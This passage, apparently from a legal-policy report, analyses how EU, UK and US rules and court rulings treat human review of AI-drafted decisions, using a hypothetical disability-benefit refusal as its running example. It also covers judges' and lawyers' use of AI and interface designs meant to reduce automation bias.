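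The provider makes this assessment itself and must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market. National authorities can ask to see that documentation. In the disability claim, an omission in the summary decides the outcome, so an authority that too readily accepts that the summary is "preparatory" would exempt the part of the system that most needs checking.

### US federal policy on high-impact AI

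In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets policy for US federal agencies' use of AI. It applies stricter practices to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and are supposed to stop using high-impact systems that don't meet them.

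An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it once it is in use and train the people who operate it. It must also arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use, for instance if meeting it would seriously impede critical operations, but must give reasons and report the waiver.

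The policy resembles the AI Act more than Article 22, because it concentrates on how an agency manages the system and doesn't prohibit automated decisions. A memorandum is an instruction from one part of government to another, so it doesn't ordinarily give a claimant a right to sue. She would have to rely on the benefits statute, constitutional due process or general administrative law.

The words "principal basis" give an agency an incentive to point to an official's signature and call the draft only an aid. In Europe, similarly, an agency can cite the signature to avoid Article 22, and a provider can call its system preparatory to avoid the AI Act. These arguments become less true as officials review the output less carefully, but the signature doesn't show how carefully they reviewed it.

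### The disability claim on paper

Suppose the official in the disability claim reads the draft refusal for twenty seconds and clicks "approve" without reading the specialist's letter on page 212. The record contains an authorised official's name, the time of approval and a well-reasoned refusal letter.

| Rule | Why the refusal passes on paper | What could show otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | An official approved it, so it was not solely automated | No record of anyone opening the medical file, or officials approving drafts that the file contradicts |
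| UK Articles 22A to 22D | The official has training and authority, and the form records human involvement | Time records showing that nobody could have considered the relevant data |
| AI Act Article 14, once it applies | The interface has a warning about automation bias and a reject button | Tests showing that officials can't find omissions with the tools provided |
| AI Act Article 26, once it applies | The agency named a trained overseer and kept the logs | Workloads that leave no time to oversee the system |

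The refusal fails the UK test, at least as the ICO interprets it, because the official did not take the relevant data into account. It probably also breaches Article 22, given the regulators' guidelines and SCHUFA, unless a national law authorises automated decisions of this kind with proper safeguards. It doesn't necessarily breach Article 14, since the official was able to disagree. The agency may have breached Article 26 if its workload made real oversight impossible, but a breach is less clear if the official had plenty of time and didn't bother.

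If the official instead spends ten minutes comparing the draft with the summary, the outcome is less certain. The official has given the draft some thought, and in a simple case a regulator might accept the summary as an adequate account of the relevant data. This summary is inadequate because it omits the letter. Neither the GDPR nor the ICO's draft specifies how much of the original evidence a person must see.

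The claimant's most practical remedy is usually an ordinary appeal on the merits. She can show the tribunal the specialist's letter and ask for a new decision, without having to prove anything about the official's state of mind. A successful appeal gets her the benefit, but the agency can keep approving drafts the same way. To challenge the practice, she would have to complain to the data protection regulator or go to court, and she would need evidence for either.

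Data protection law may help the claimant get evidence. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can find out when, and for what purposes, an organisation's staff consulted their data, but normally not the names of those staff. The claimant could therefore ask when anyone at the agency consulted her medical file. If nobody consulted it between its arrival and the refusal, she would have strong evidence against the agency. UK courts may take the ruling into account, but it doesn't bind them.

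The GDPR's accountability principle also helps her, because it requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Once she has raised a serious doubt, she can argue that the agency must show that its official was really involved, much as the Dutch court expected of Uber. She is therefore better placed than an American claimant, who faces a strong presumption that officials did their duty and generally cannot question them about how they decided.

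The greater obstacle is that she may not know AI was involved. The GDPR's specific disclosure duty covers only automated decisions, and the agency regards this one as human. Article 26 of the AI Act will require the agency to tell her, but for an existing system that duty may not apply until 2030. Article 86 of the Act provides a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision. The 2026 regulation did not postpone this right, but the right depends on a classification of high-risk systems that does not apply until December 2027, so she could have trouble relying on it before then.

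The claimant would in some ways be better off if the agency admitted its decisions were automated. In the UK, she would then be entitled to information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. If the agency presents the refusal as an official's decision, it will offer none of these safeguards, and she must show that the human involvement was not meaningful before she can insist on them. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to keep an official in the process, even if that official contributes nothing to the decision.

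Proving the breach would not automatically get her the benefit. The GDPR allows her to seek a court remedy and compensation for any damage, but national administrative law determines what happens to the refusal. A court might send the claim back for a proper decision, and the agency could refuse it again after reading the file.

Regulators can look beyond one claim and could find a pattern that no individual claimant can see. A data protection authority can demand records from the agency, including the share of drafts that officials approve, the time they spend on each and the results of any tests with wrong drafts. Under the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, will be able to obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the system.

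They help only if the regulator investigates. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that the ICO had been threatened with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints. Critics called its new way of sorting them a "digital bin". A claimant who suspects that nobody read her file might therefore complain to the ICO and get no investigation.

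## What courts and lawyers may delegate

A claimant who appeals against a refusal needs a judge to examine her case afresh, and may need a lawyer to argue it. Judges and lawyers also use AI, under different rules from a benefits agency. Four texts cover much of the ground:

- The EU's AI Act applies to some court software.
- Italy's Law 132 of 2025 has separate articles on judges and on the professions.
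- The English judiciary's guidance to its own members, in its October 2025 version, lists suitable and unsuitable uses.
- Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association (ABA), issued in July 2024, explains how US lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI.

None of them contains a complete list of tasks, but together they suggest three groups.

| Group | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | Removing names from judgments | AI Act, recital 61 |
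| Free to delegate | Writing routine emails for a judge | English judicial guidance |
| Delegable with checking | Summarising long documents for a judge | English judicial guidance |
| Delegable with checking | Summarising a large set of contracts for a client | ABA Opinion 512 |
| Reserved to a person | Interpreting the law, assessing evidence and ruling | Italy's Law 132, Article 15 |
| Reserved to a person | Advising a client | ABA Opinion 512 |

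Courts and lawyers remain responsible even for tasks they may freely delegate. If software leaves a child's name in a published judgment, for example, the court has still made a mistake.

The tasks that need checking are harder, because these texts rarely specify how much checking is enough. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate doesn't necessarily have to read every contract in the full set. That is sensible for standard contracts, but accurate summaries of those are weak evidence that the tool will summarize an unusual one correctly. In *AI Tests Lawyers' Will to Keep Training the Models in Our Minds*, Wang, chief innovation officer of the law firm Cooley, gives the example of a clean summary that misdescribes the clause a takeover would trigger.

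### Court software under the AI Act

Annex III, point 8 of the AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Because the entry covers assistance, a tool can be high-risk even if a judge makes every decision. The oversight duties in Article 14 will apply to most new systems of this kind from December 2027.

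Whether the entry covers a tool depends largely on what the provider intended it for. A company that sells a general chatbot may not intend it for deciding cases, so a judge who consults one privately may be using a tool outside the entry. Outsiders are also least likely to notice this use. A court that formally adopts the chatbot for legal analysis might itself become the provider under the Act, with the provider's duties. Some tools that only improve finished human work are exempt, which could include software that polishes the wording of a judge's completed ruling. Law firms' own tools fall outside point 8 because that point concerns judicial authorities.

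Recital 61 explains the purpose of the entry. AI may support judges, but the final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret the Act but doesn't impose a duty by itself. Recital 61 also focuses on the final decision. A judge could let software settle what the medical evidence proves and which precedent applies, then choose the outcome that follows. That judge would have made the final decision but surrendered nearly all the reasoning behind it.

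### Whether judges must reason or only decide

Italy's law keeps more of the reasoning with the judge. When courts use AI, Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling. A judge who lets software assess the medical evidence therefore breaches the article, even if the judge chooses the outcome. But the article also lets the justice ministry regulate the use of AI for "simplifying" judicial work. A draft ruling with the evidence already assessed would greatly simplify that work, and a judge who signed it would formally have made each of the reserved decisions.

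Colombia's Constitutional Court addressed reasoning more directly in ruling T-323 of 2024, which includes the principle that AI must not replace human reasoning. It reviewed a January 2023 case in which a Cartagena judge decided whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment. The judge ruled for the child and included ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions in his judgment. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. It accepted AI for administrative work and for correcting or summarising text, but not for interpreting evidence or resolving cases. It also ordered the body that administers the courts to issue guidelines, which that body did in December 2024.

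Whether a judge reached a decision before consulting the AI is a useful test, but usually only the judge knows the answer. A judge can also pass the test with very little reasoning, by deciding on instinct and then asking a chatbot for reasons. American judges sometimes complain that an opinion "won't write", meaning that trying to justify a conclusion has exposed a flaw in it. A language model can nearly always write the opinion, so a judge who delegates the reasons loses that warning.

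The English guidance advises judges against using AI for legal analysis, or for research they can't verify. Under the guidance, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name and are expected to read the underlying documents. In 2025, the tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the papers in a dispute over access to documents. He said he had checked the summaries and that the weighing of the arguments was entirely his own. Disclosing this is good practice, but the guidance doesn't generally require judges to describe their preparatory work, so most losing parties won't get such a statement.

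In their interim guidance of July 2025, the US federal courts caution against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and ask users to verify AI-generated content. The guidance largely leaves individual courts to set their own policies. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes the American approach as cautious and fragmented, and contrasts it with Brazil's national rules. Brazil bans some court uses of AI, such as predicting from someone's personality traits whether they will reoffend, and attaches safeguards to others. A ban is much easier to enforce than a duty to think for oneself, because an inspector can check whether a court has the software.

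A correct answer from an AI tool can conceal poor reasoning. Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas who has AI prepare timelines before hearings, describes an example in *Judging AI* (2025). He had presided over a challenge to a Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcripts. After publishing his ruling on one set of claims, he asked an AI tool using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to analyse one of them. The tool produced twelve pages, of which only two or three were relevant, but it applied the same legal standard as he had. Rodriguez suspected that it used this standard only because the plaintiffs, who argued for it, had filed more briefs than the defendants. If he was right, a judge who checked only whether the standard was correct would have missed the problem.

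Rodriguez previously wrote that he would not use generative AI to draft orders he filed, but he now sometimes does so after deciding how to rule. This practice only partly fits the Colombian ruling. He still makes the decision himself, but an AI draft may contain reasons he would not have thought of, and he has to examine them before adopting them.

### Lawyers' duties of competence, supervision and candour

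Lawyers have more freedom than judges, because a client can choose what to pay them for. Opinion 512 is advisory (the states set the binding rules), but it gives a clear account of three duties that limit delegation:

- **Competence.** Lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, and check its output as closely as the task requires.
- **Supervision.** Managers must set policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff follow their professional duties.
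- **Candour.** Before filing anything, lawyers must review the analysis as well as the citations, and correct misstatements, missing controlling authority and misleading arguments.

The opinion also warns lawyers not to rely solely on AI for work that calls for professional judgment, including advising clients and negotiating their claims. In EDRM's essay on delegation, the retired Florida judge Ralph Artigliere recommends deciding beforehand "what may be assisted and what must be owned". AI may summarise a witness's testimony, for example, but the lawyer must decide which testimony matters. This is a good rule if the lawyer also looks at the transcript, because a lawyer who has only the summary can choose only from the testimony the system included.

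Article 13 of Italy's Law 132 allows lawyers and other intellectual professionals to use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and their own intellectual work must predominate. They must also tell the client, in clear and simple language, which AI systems they use. Opinion 512 requires disclosure only in some circumstances, such as when the client asks or when the output will influence a significant decision.

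It is unclear how to measure whether the lawyer's work predominates. A lawyer who spends an hour finding the one serious flaw in a twenty-page AI draft contributes more judgment than one who spends three hours correcting its punctuation, even though the second works longer and may change more words.

### Ayinde and the duty to check

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which joined two cases. In the first, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five nonexistent cases against a London council. In the second, a businessman was suing a bank, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited in the court documents did not exist, according to BIICL's *AI fabricated citations and the legal profession*. He had found the authorities using AI and other online tools, and his solicitor had relied on the research without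 checking it.

The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check that research against authoritative sources, such as official databases of legislation and judgments, before using it in their work. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it does when they rely on a trainee's work. The court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so.

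The possible sanctions range from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. In *Ayinde*, the barrister and solicitor had already been ordered to pay costs, and the High Court referred them to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them. It also referred the solicitor in the bank case to the regulator.

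In August 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). It tells solicitors to make sure that the cases they cite are genuine and relevant, have a verifiable citation and advance the argument. Confirming that a case exists is not enough, because someone has to read the case and understand the argument to know whether the case advances it.

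### Mazur and who conducts a case

A separate English dispute concerned who is in charge of a lawsuit. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only an authorised person, such as a solicitor, may conduct litigation, and anyone else who does so may be committing a crime. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* notes that conducting litigation is defined narrowly and covers only formal steps in proceedings, not giving legal advice.

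The case began as a dispute over unpaid legal fees. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the claim had been issued by a firm's head of commercial litigation, who was not authorised to conduct litigation. In 2025, the High Court ruled that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The ruling threatened the working methods of many firms, which rely on experienced staff who are not solicitors.

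The Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026) reversed that ruling on 31 March. Unauthorised staff may now carry out these tasks on behalf of an authorised person who supervises them properly and remains responsible for the work. Some tasks need prior approval, while routine ones need less control, according to the passages quoted in Mondaq's *Court of Appeal overturns ruling in CILEX and others v Mazur*. A solicitor's name on the file is not enough, since the court looked to "the reality" of whether the unauthorised person was working on the solicitor's behalf, as quoted in Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026).

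The ruling is about people, and nobody has yet applied it to an AI system. Datoo, a Law Society council member who runs a legal technology company, doubts that a solicitor is really conducting a case if software selects the next step, writes the pleading and triggers its filing, and the solicitor gives the work only nominal review. He compares the solicitor to a fuse, which doesn't direct the current but fails when something goes wrong.

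*Effective supervision*, which the SRA (2026) updated in June to reflect the appeal, lists signs that an unauthorised person may have taken over, including making substantive decisions about the proceedings and determining strategy. It would be sensible to check for the same signs when using software. For AI-assisted work, the guidance requires suitable human review and an authorised individual with ultimate responsibility.

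*Mazur* still doesn't require the solicitor to think about every case. The SRA accepts that a supervisor of low-risk, standardised work may need to see only a small sample, provided it includes work that staff haven't chosen to show them. But in one of its fictional examples, paralegals advise buyers using a template for a developer's leases, and nobody reads the new terms when the developer changes them. The mistake goes unnoticed for more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. Because the template was once correct, a solicitor could have used good judgment in approving it and still have lost control later.

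### Real citations and surrendered reasoning

A lawyer can satisfy most sanction rulings by checking that every cited case exists and every quotation is accurate, without ever considering the argument. A routine insolvency application shows how wide the gap between checking citations and considering the argument can be.

In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Judge Mullen asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI tool, which generated false text for a rule. The tool's output repeatedly included advice to check the wording against an official source, but there is no sign that the solicitor did. A partner who didn't know AI was involved replied that the draft letter looked "good to go".

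Mullen looked up the rule and found that it contained nothing of the kind. In its second letter, the firm described the invented text as a summary of several other provisions. A senior associate approved the letter after checking that it reported those provisions accurately. The provisions were real, but the explanation was false. On the evidence, nobody had drawn any conclusion from them, and the AI wrote the explanation afterwards because the junior solicitor asked for one.

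The second letter is therefore a better example of surrendered reasoning than the first. No one had reasoned from its references, and looking them up could not reveal that. Mullen wrote that the junior solicitor seemed to have "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process", and that lawyers cannot outsource legal research or legal reasoning to AI. He made no final findings of fact and had not heard from the junior solicitor. He publicly criticised the firm and the two supervisors. He left the investigation to the SRA, to which the firm had reported itself, and decided that contempt proceedings would be disproportionate.

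His statement of the duty covers reasoning, but a false quotation led him to ask for an explanation and brought 59 pages of AI chats to light. If the first letter had instead stretched the meaning of a real rule, he would probably have rejected the argument without learning how the firm had produced it.

Courts have good reasons to concentrate on false material. A judge can establish in minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, whereas a bad argument may come from a lawyer who thought hard and was wrong. Punishing weak reasoning would also discourage lawyers from trying new arguments. English solicitors' submissions need only be "properly arguable", a standard that a competent AI draft will often meet.

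Omissions are even harder to address. The SRA's code requires solicitors to tell the court about relevant cases "of which you are aware", and the ABA's model rules similarly cover adverse authority known to the lawyer. A lawyer who adopts an AI system's research without looking further may never learn of a precedent it left out. That lawyer may still be in breach of the duty of competence, but the duty of candour covers fewer cases the less the lawyer knows.

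The available figures fit this pattern. The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette. The issues under investigation include inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. These failures all leave evidence, which a poorly considered argument with accurate citations usually does not.

### When opponents and liability catch bad reasoning

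Defenders of the current rules can reply that regulators don't need to police reasoning because other people already do. An opposing lawyer is paid to find the weak step in an argument, a judge can reject the argument, and a client who loses money through careless advice can sue. Defenders can point to *Ayinde* as an example of the system working, since the council's lawyers looked for the cases cited against it and couldn't find them.

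Liability may also become a stronger incentive. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a legal statement concluding that existing English law can deal with losses caused by AI (Enyo Law, *Liability in the age of AI*). Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* calls the statement authoritative, though it doesn't bind courts. Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* predicts that AI misuse will produce a new kind of professional negligence claim.

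This reply is convincing for a large commercial dispute but weaker when nobody tests the work. Mullen observed that the court was particularly exposed to being misled because the application before him was uncontested. Much legal advice never reaches a court, so a client who settles a claim for too little because an AI system missed a precedent may never find out.

Negligence law also compensates only for loss, so the client normally has to show that the lawyer fell below a reasonable standard and that this affected the result. If the AI's advice was correct, the client usually has no claim, even if they paid for judgment the lawyer never exercised. Judges in England and the United States are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings, so a litigant's main protection against a judge who surrenders their judgment to AI is an appeal.

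An opponent's scrutiny helps less if both sides and the judge rely on similar AI systems, because all three could miss the same precedent. This risk is smaller when opposing lawyers investigate the case for themselves, because they have different instructions and may ask the systems different questions.

Unrepresented parties are the most exposed to AI's mistakes. They may not recognise a weak legal argument, and they seldom know which document or precedent is missing. The New Law Journal's *Justice at the algorithm's edge* (2026) mentions proposals for AI-assisted decisions in low-value claims in England. A lawyer may cost more than such a claim is worth, so courts would be introducing AI where the parties are least likely to catch its errors.

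In a disability appeal, the tribunal can make up for some of this. British benefits tribunals are inquisitorial, which means they investigate the facts and don't just choose between the parties' arguments. A tribunal judge who reads the medical file can find the specialist's letter even if the claimant doesn't know it matters, but a judge who reads only the AI summary will miss it too.

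## Designing the review of a single case so that the person judges

An official is more likely to find the specialist's letter in the disability claim if the agency's software sends them to the file before it shows them a draft refusal. Software can also present arguments instead of a conclusion, or require written reasons before it accepts a decision. Researchers have tested several such safeguards, which act on one person deciding one case. Most participants were doctors, students or online volunteers, so the results are only a rough guide to how officials would behave.

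### A provisional view first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step to a procedure to make someone think before accepting an AI output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ways to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In one forcing design, participants answered before they saw the suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in a third they saw it only if they clicked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than showing a suggestion and its explanation straight away, but participants gave the most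 effective designs the worst ratings. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing, although Shaw and Nave's results on puzzles suggest that they need it less.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who ignore interruptions when there are too many.

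Reviewers can still benefit from the AI's opinion if they see it only after forming their own. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Showing the AI's opinion early has a known risk. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people almost stopped saying "I don't know" when shown advice, even if they hadn't asked for it.

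Recording a view first gives the official limited protection against an AI's arguments. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had answered before talking to the AI system, and many still gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Recording a view is more useful because it makes the official read the file before a draft suggests what to look for, and because it shows afterwards what the official thought at the time.

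The main drawback is the time officials need to read enough to form a view. The step fails if the official clicks "refuse" at random to make the draft appear, or bases the view on the AI's two-page summary, which omits the letter. The agency therefore has to hide the summary as well as the draft. An official who has committed to a view may also resist a draft that is right, so the procedure needs a point at which the official can easily change that view.

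### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Designers often have an AI system explain its answer so that people can judge the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. It suggests this is because an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

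*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI system's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when they saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right. This comparison needs some caution because Cohen and colleagues revised their analysis in August 2026 and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of support works for every task.

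Citations can mislead too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI help. The study also looked at cases in which a doctor and the AI disagreed at first:

| What doctors did | No cited source seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 34% | 77% |
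| Resisted the AI's answer when it was wrong | 92% | 35% |

The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because the AI had already convinced them. Even so, a genuine source next to a wrong answer is dangerous, because it makes the answer look as if someone has checked it. The second letter from Pinsent Masons also paired real provisions with a false explanation.

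*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A draft refusal should therefore link each factual statement to the page that supports it, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. But these links won't lead the reviewer to a document that the draft omits. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people checking factual claims opened the underlying evidence less often when they also had a fluent explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. A refusal that omits the letter may not seem either, so the reviewer may not go back to the file.

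Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can also be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. An official who finds the draft's reasons sound has good grounds for adopting them, but hasn't learned why the system proposed a refusal.

### Arguments on both sides

Software can show the evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach, which he calls "evaluative AI", and the best legal test of it so far is encouraging.

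In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the legal provision that each post broke. The AI gave one group a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and gave another group arguments for and against several provisions. A third group had no AI. Each participant with AI saw one correct output and one with a planted error.

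| | One recommendation | Arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gain is large, especially given that the wrong provision still came with the stronger supporting arguments. It was greatest when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. The 4.7-point loss when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. If the loss is real, presenting arguments on both sides improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven. An agency with a more accurate system would then do better to let officials see the recommendation at some point.

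Just listing alternatives may not help. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists did best when a language model explained its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The difference may arise because such a list leaves out the arguments against each option, but the tasks also differed.

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that one AI system act as devil's advocate against another. The paper describes a design but doesn't report a trial of it. In the disability claim, both systems would need the whole file, because neither can use a letter it never received.

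### Reasons tied to the file

Writing reasons can reveal a gap in the reasoning that an official would miss when reading a draft. An official who has to name the page that counts most against a refusal must look for one. General reasons are much less informative now that AI can write them easily, so the form should require the official to cite specific evidence against the decision and explain why it did not prevail.

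Sekwenz and colleagues' participants also wrote reasons, which two trained raters scored. The scores did not differ reliably between the three groups, and among participants who had AI, they were not reliably lower when the AI was wrong. A supervisor therefore can't expect weak reasons to reveal a wrong decision. Nobody seems to have tested whether requiring reasons with page references reduces surrender, so the argument for them rests on how they are expected to work.

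Writing reasons takes a few minutes per file, and it doesn't work if officials reuse stock phrases. Requiring reasons only from officials who reject a draft can also do harm, because agreeing becomes the easier choice, as it was for the Polish clerks who feared trouble with their supervisors. Agencies should also require reasons from officials who agree.

### More friction for graver and less certain cases

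Friction is effort that a procedure adds on purpose, such as warnings and questions. If every file triggers the same ones, officials will learn to click through them, so an agency should save the most demanding steps for cases where a mistake is more likely or would be serious.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a cue of this kind in a medical trial. The trial gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic light with a rating averaged from three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9 points). The trial can't show which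 part of the cue helped.

The extra models cost little to run, but reviewers may treat a green light as permission not to read. If all three models assess the draft against the same two-page summary, they will all miss the letter and show green. The models should work from the original file, and every proposed refusal should get a full review, whatever the colour of the light.

### Feedback and training

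People can adjust their trust only if they learn when the system was wrong. Feedback combined with payment roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants rejected. Benefits officials rarely get such feedback, because a successful appeal usually goes to someone else.

An agency can instead tell officials about the system's recent mistakes on similar files, for instance that it tends to skip scanned letters. Blanchard and colleagues cite research from three fields in which descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people verify errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Someone has to find those mistakes first, and appeals reveal wrong refusals but almost never wrong grants. Officials may also overreact to a few vivid failures and start rejecting good drafts.

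General training looks weaker. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, and half of them then received advice with errors in three of six cases. They still anchored on confident wrong recommendations. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial shows that the training wasn't enough, but it can't show whether it helped a little. The course for Pakistani judges changed how they used JudgeGPT, but nobody measured whether they caught more of its mistakes.

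### Warning labels

A label is the easiest safeguard to add and one of the least reliable. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, randomly assigned 2,610 people to see one of three banners or none while they discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One banner only identified the chatbot as AI. A stronger one added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

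The plain banner had no detectable effect. The stronger ones slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their view of its objectivity. But no banner reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The results don't rule out a small benefit on the first measure, and a personal quarrel, unlike a legal case, has no file to check. The results still matter for law, because an official may distrust a system and follow it anyway.

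Warnings worked better in other experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students classified fictional tissue samples by colour with help from a biased AI system. Telling them that the system was wrong 20% of the time reduced their acceptance of its errors more than telling them that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also gave some protection, but people who used the AI with this warning still made more errors than people without AI. The mistakes in this task were visible on the screen, unlike a missing letter.

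The wording of a warning may matter. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), users disliked vague, repeated warnings and preferred specific prompts such as "double-check for accuracy". This preference doesn't show that specific prompts change what people do. A benefits agency could make the prompt more specific by naming the records that the draft does not cite. A general banner would be a weak way for a provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, which the AI Act requires.

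### Which of an agent's steps a person should approve

An AI agent makes review harder because the official has to check a series of actions instead of one draft. In the disability claim, an agent might sort the records, request missing ones, write the summary, draft the letter and send it, and a mistake in an early step can affect all the later ones.

Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that bear on how closely someone should oversee it, including how serious a failure would be, how uncertain the outcome is, how easily someone can verify it and whether anyone can undo it. Drafting an email is reversible, for example, but sending it isn't. Applied to the claim, these features suggest different controls for different steps:

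| Agent's step | Can the agency undo it? | Is it easy to check? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put records in date order | Yes | Yes | A log |
| Choose which records matter | Yes, if someone notices | No | The official sees the unused records before deciding |
| Send the claimant's details to a doctor | No | Yes | Approval beforehand |
| Draft a letter | Yes | Partly | No approval until the decision |
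| Send a refusal or stop a payment | Often only after harm | No | Full review beforehand |

Asking for approval at every step trains people to consent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Nearly every request is harmless, so approving is nearly always right, and refusing delays the work. An official with seven minutes to review 40 requests has about ten seconds for each, compared with 105 seconds if there were only four.

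Approving a plan in advance doesn't solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Ho and Martin tested an agent that read only the top ten results of each search. A plan to search the public comments for objections would have looked fine without revealing that limit. The official needs to see what the agent covered, such as "10 of 640 results read", as well as the plan.

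Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to stop and ask when an instruction is ambiguous. This would be useful, but they acknowledge that current models tend to be overconfident. The agency should therefore program the compulsory stops into the software rather than let the agent decide when to stop.

### The disability claim, step by step

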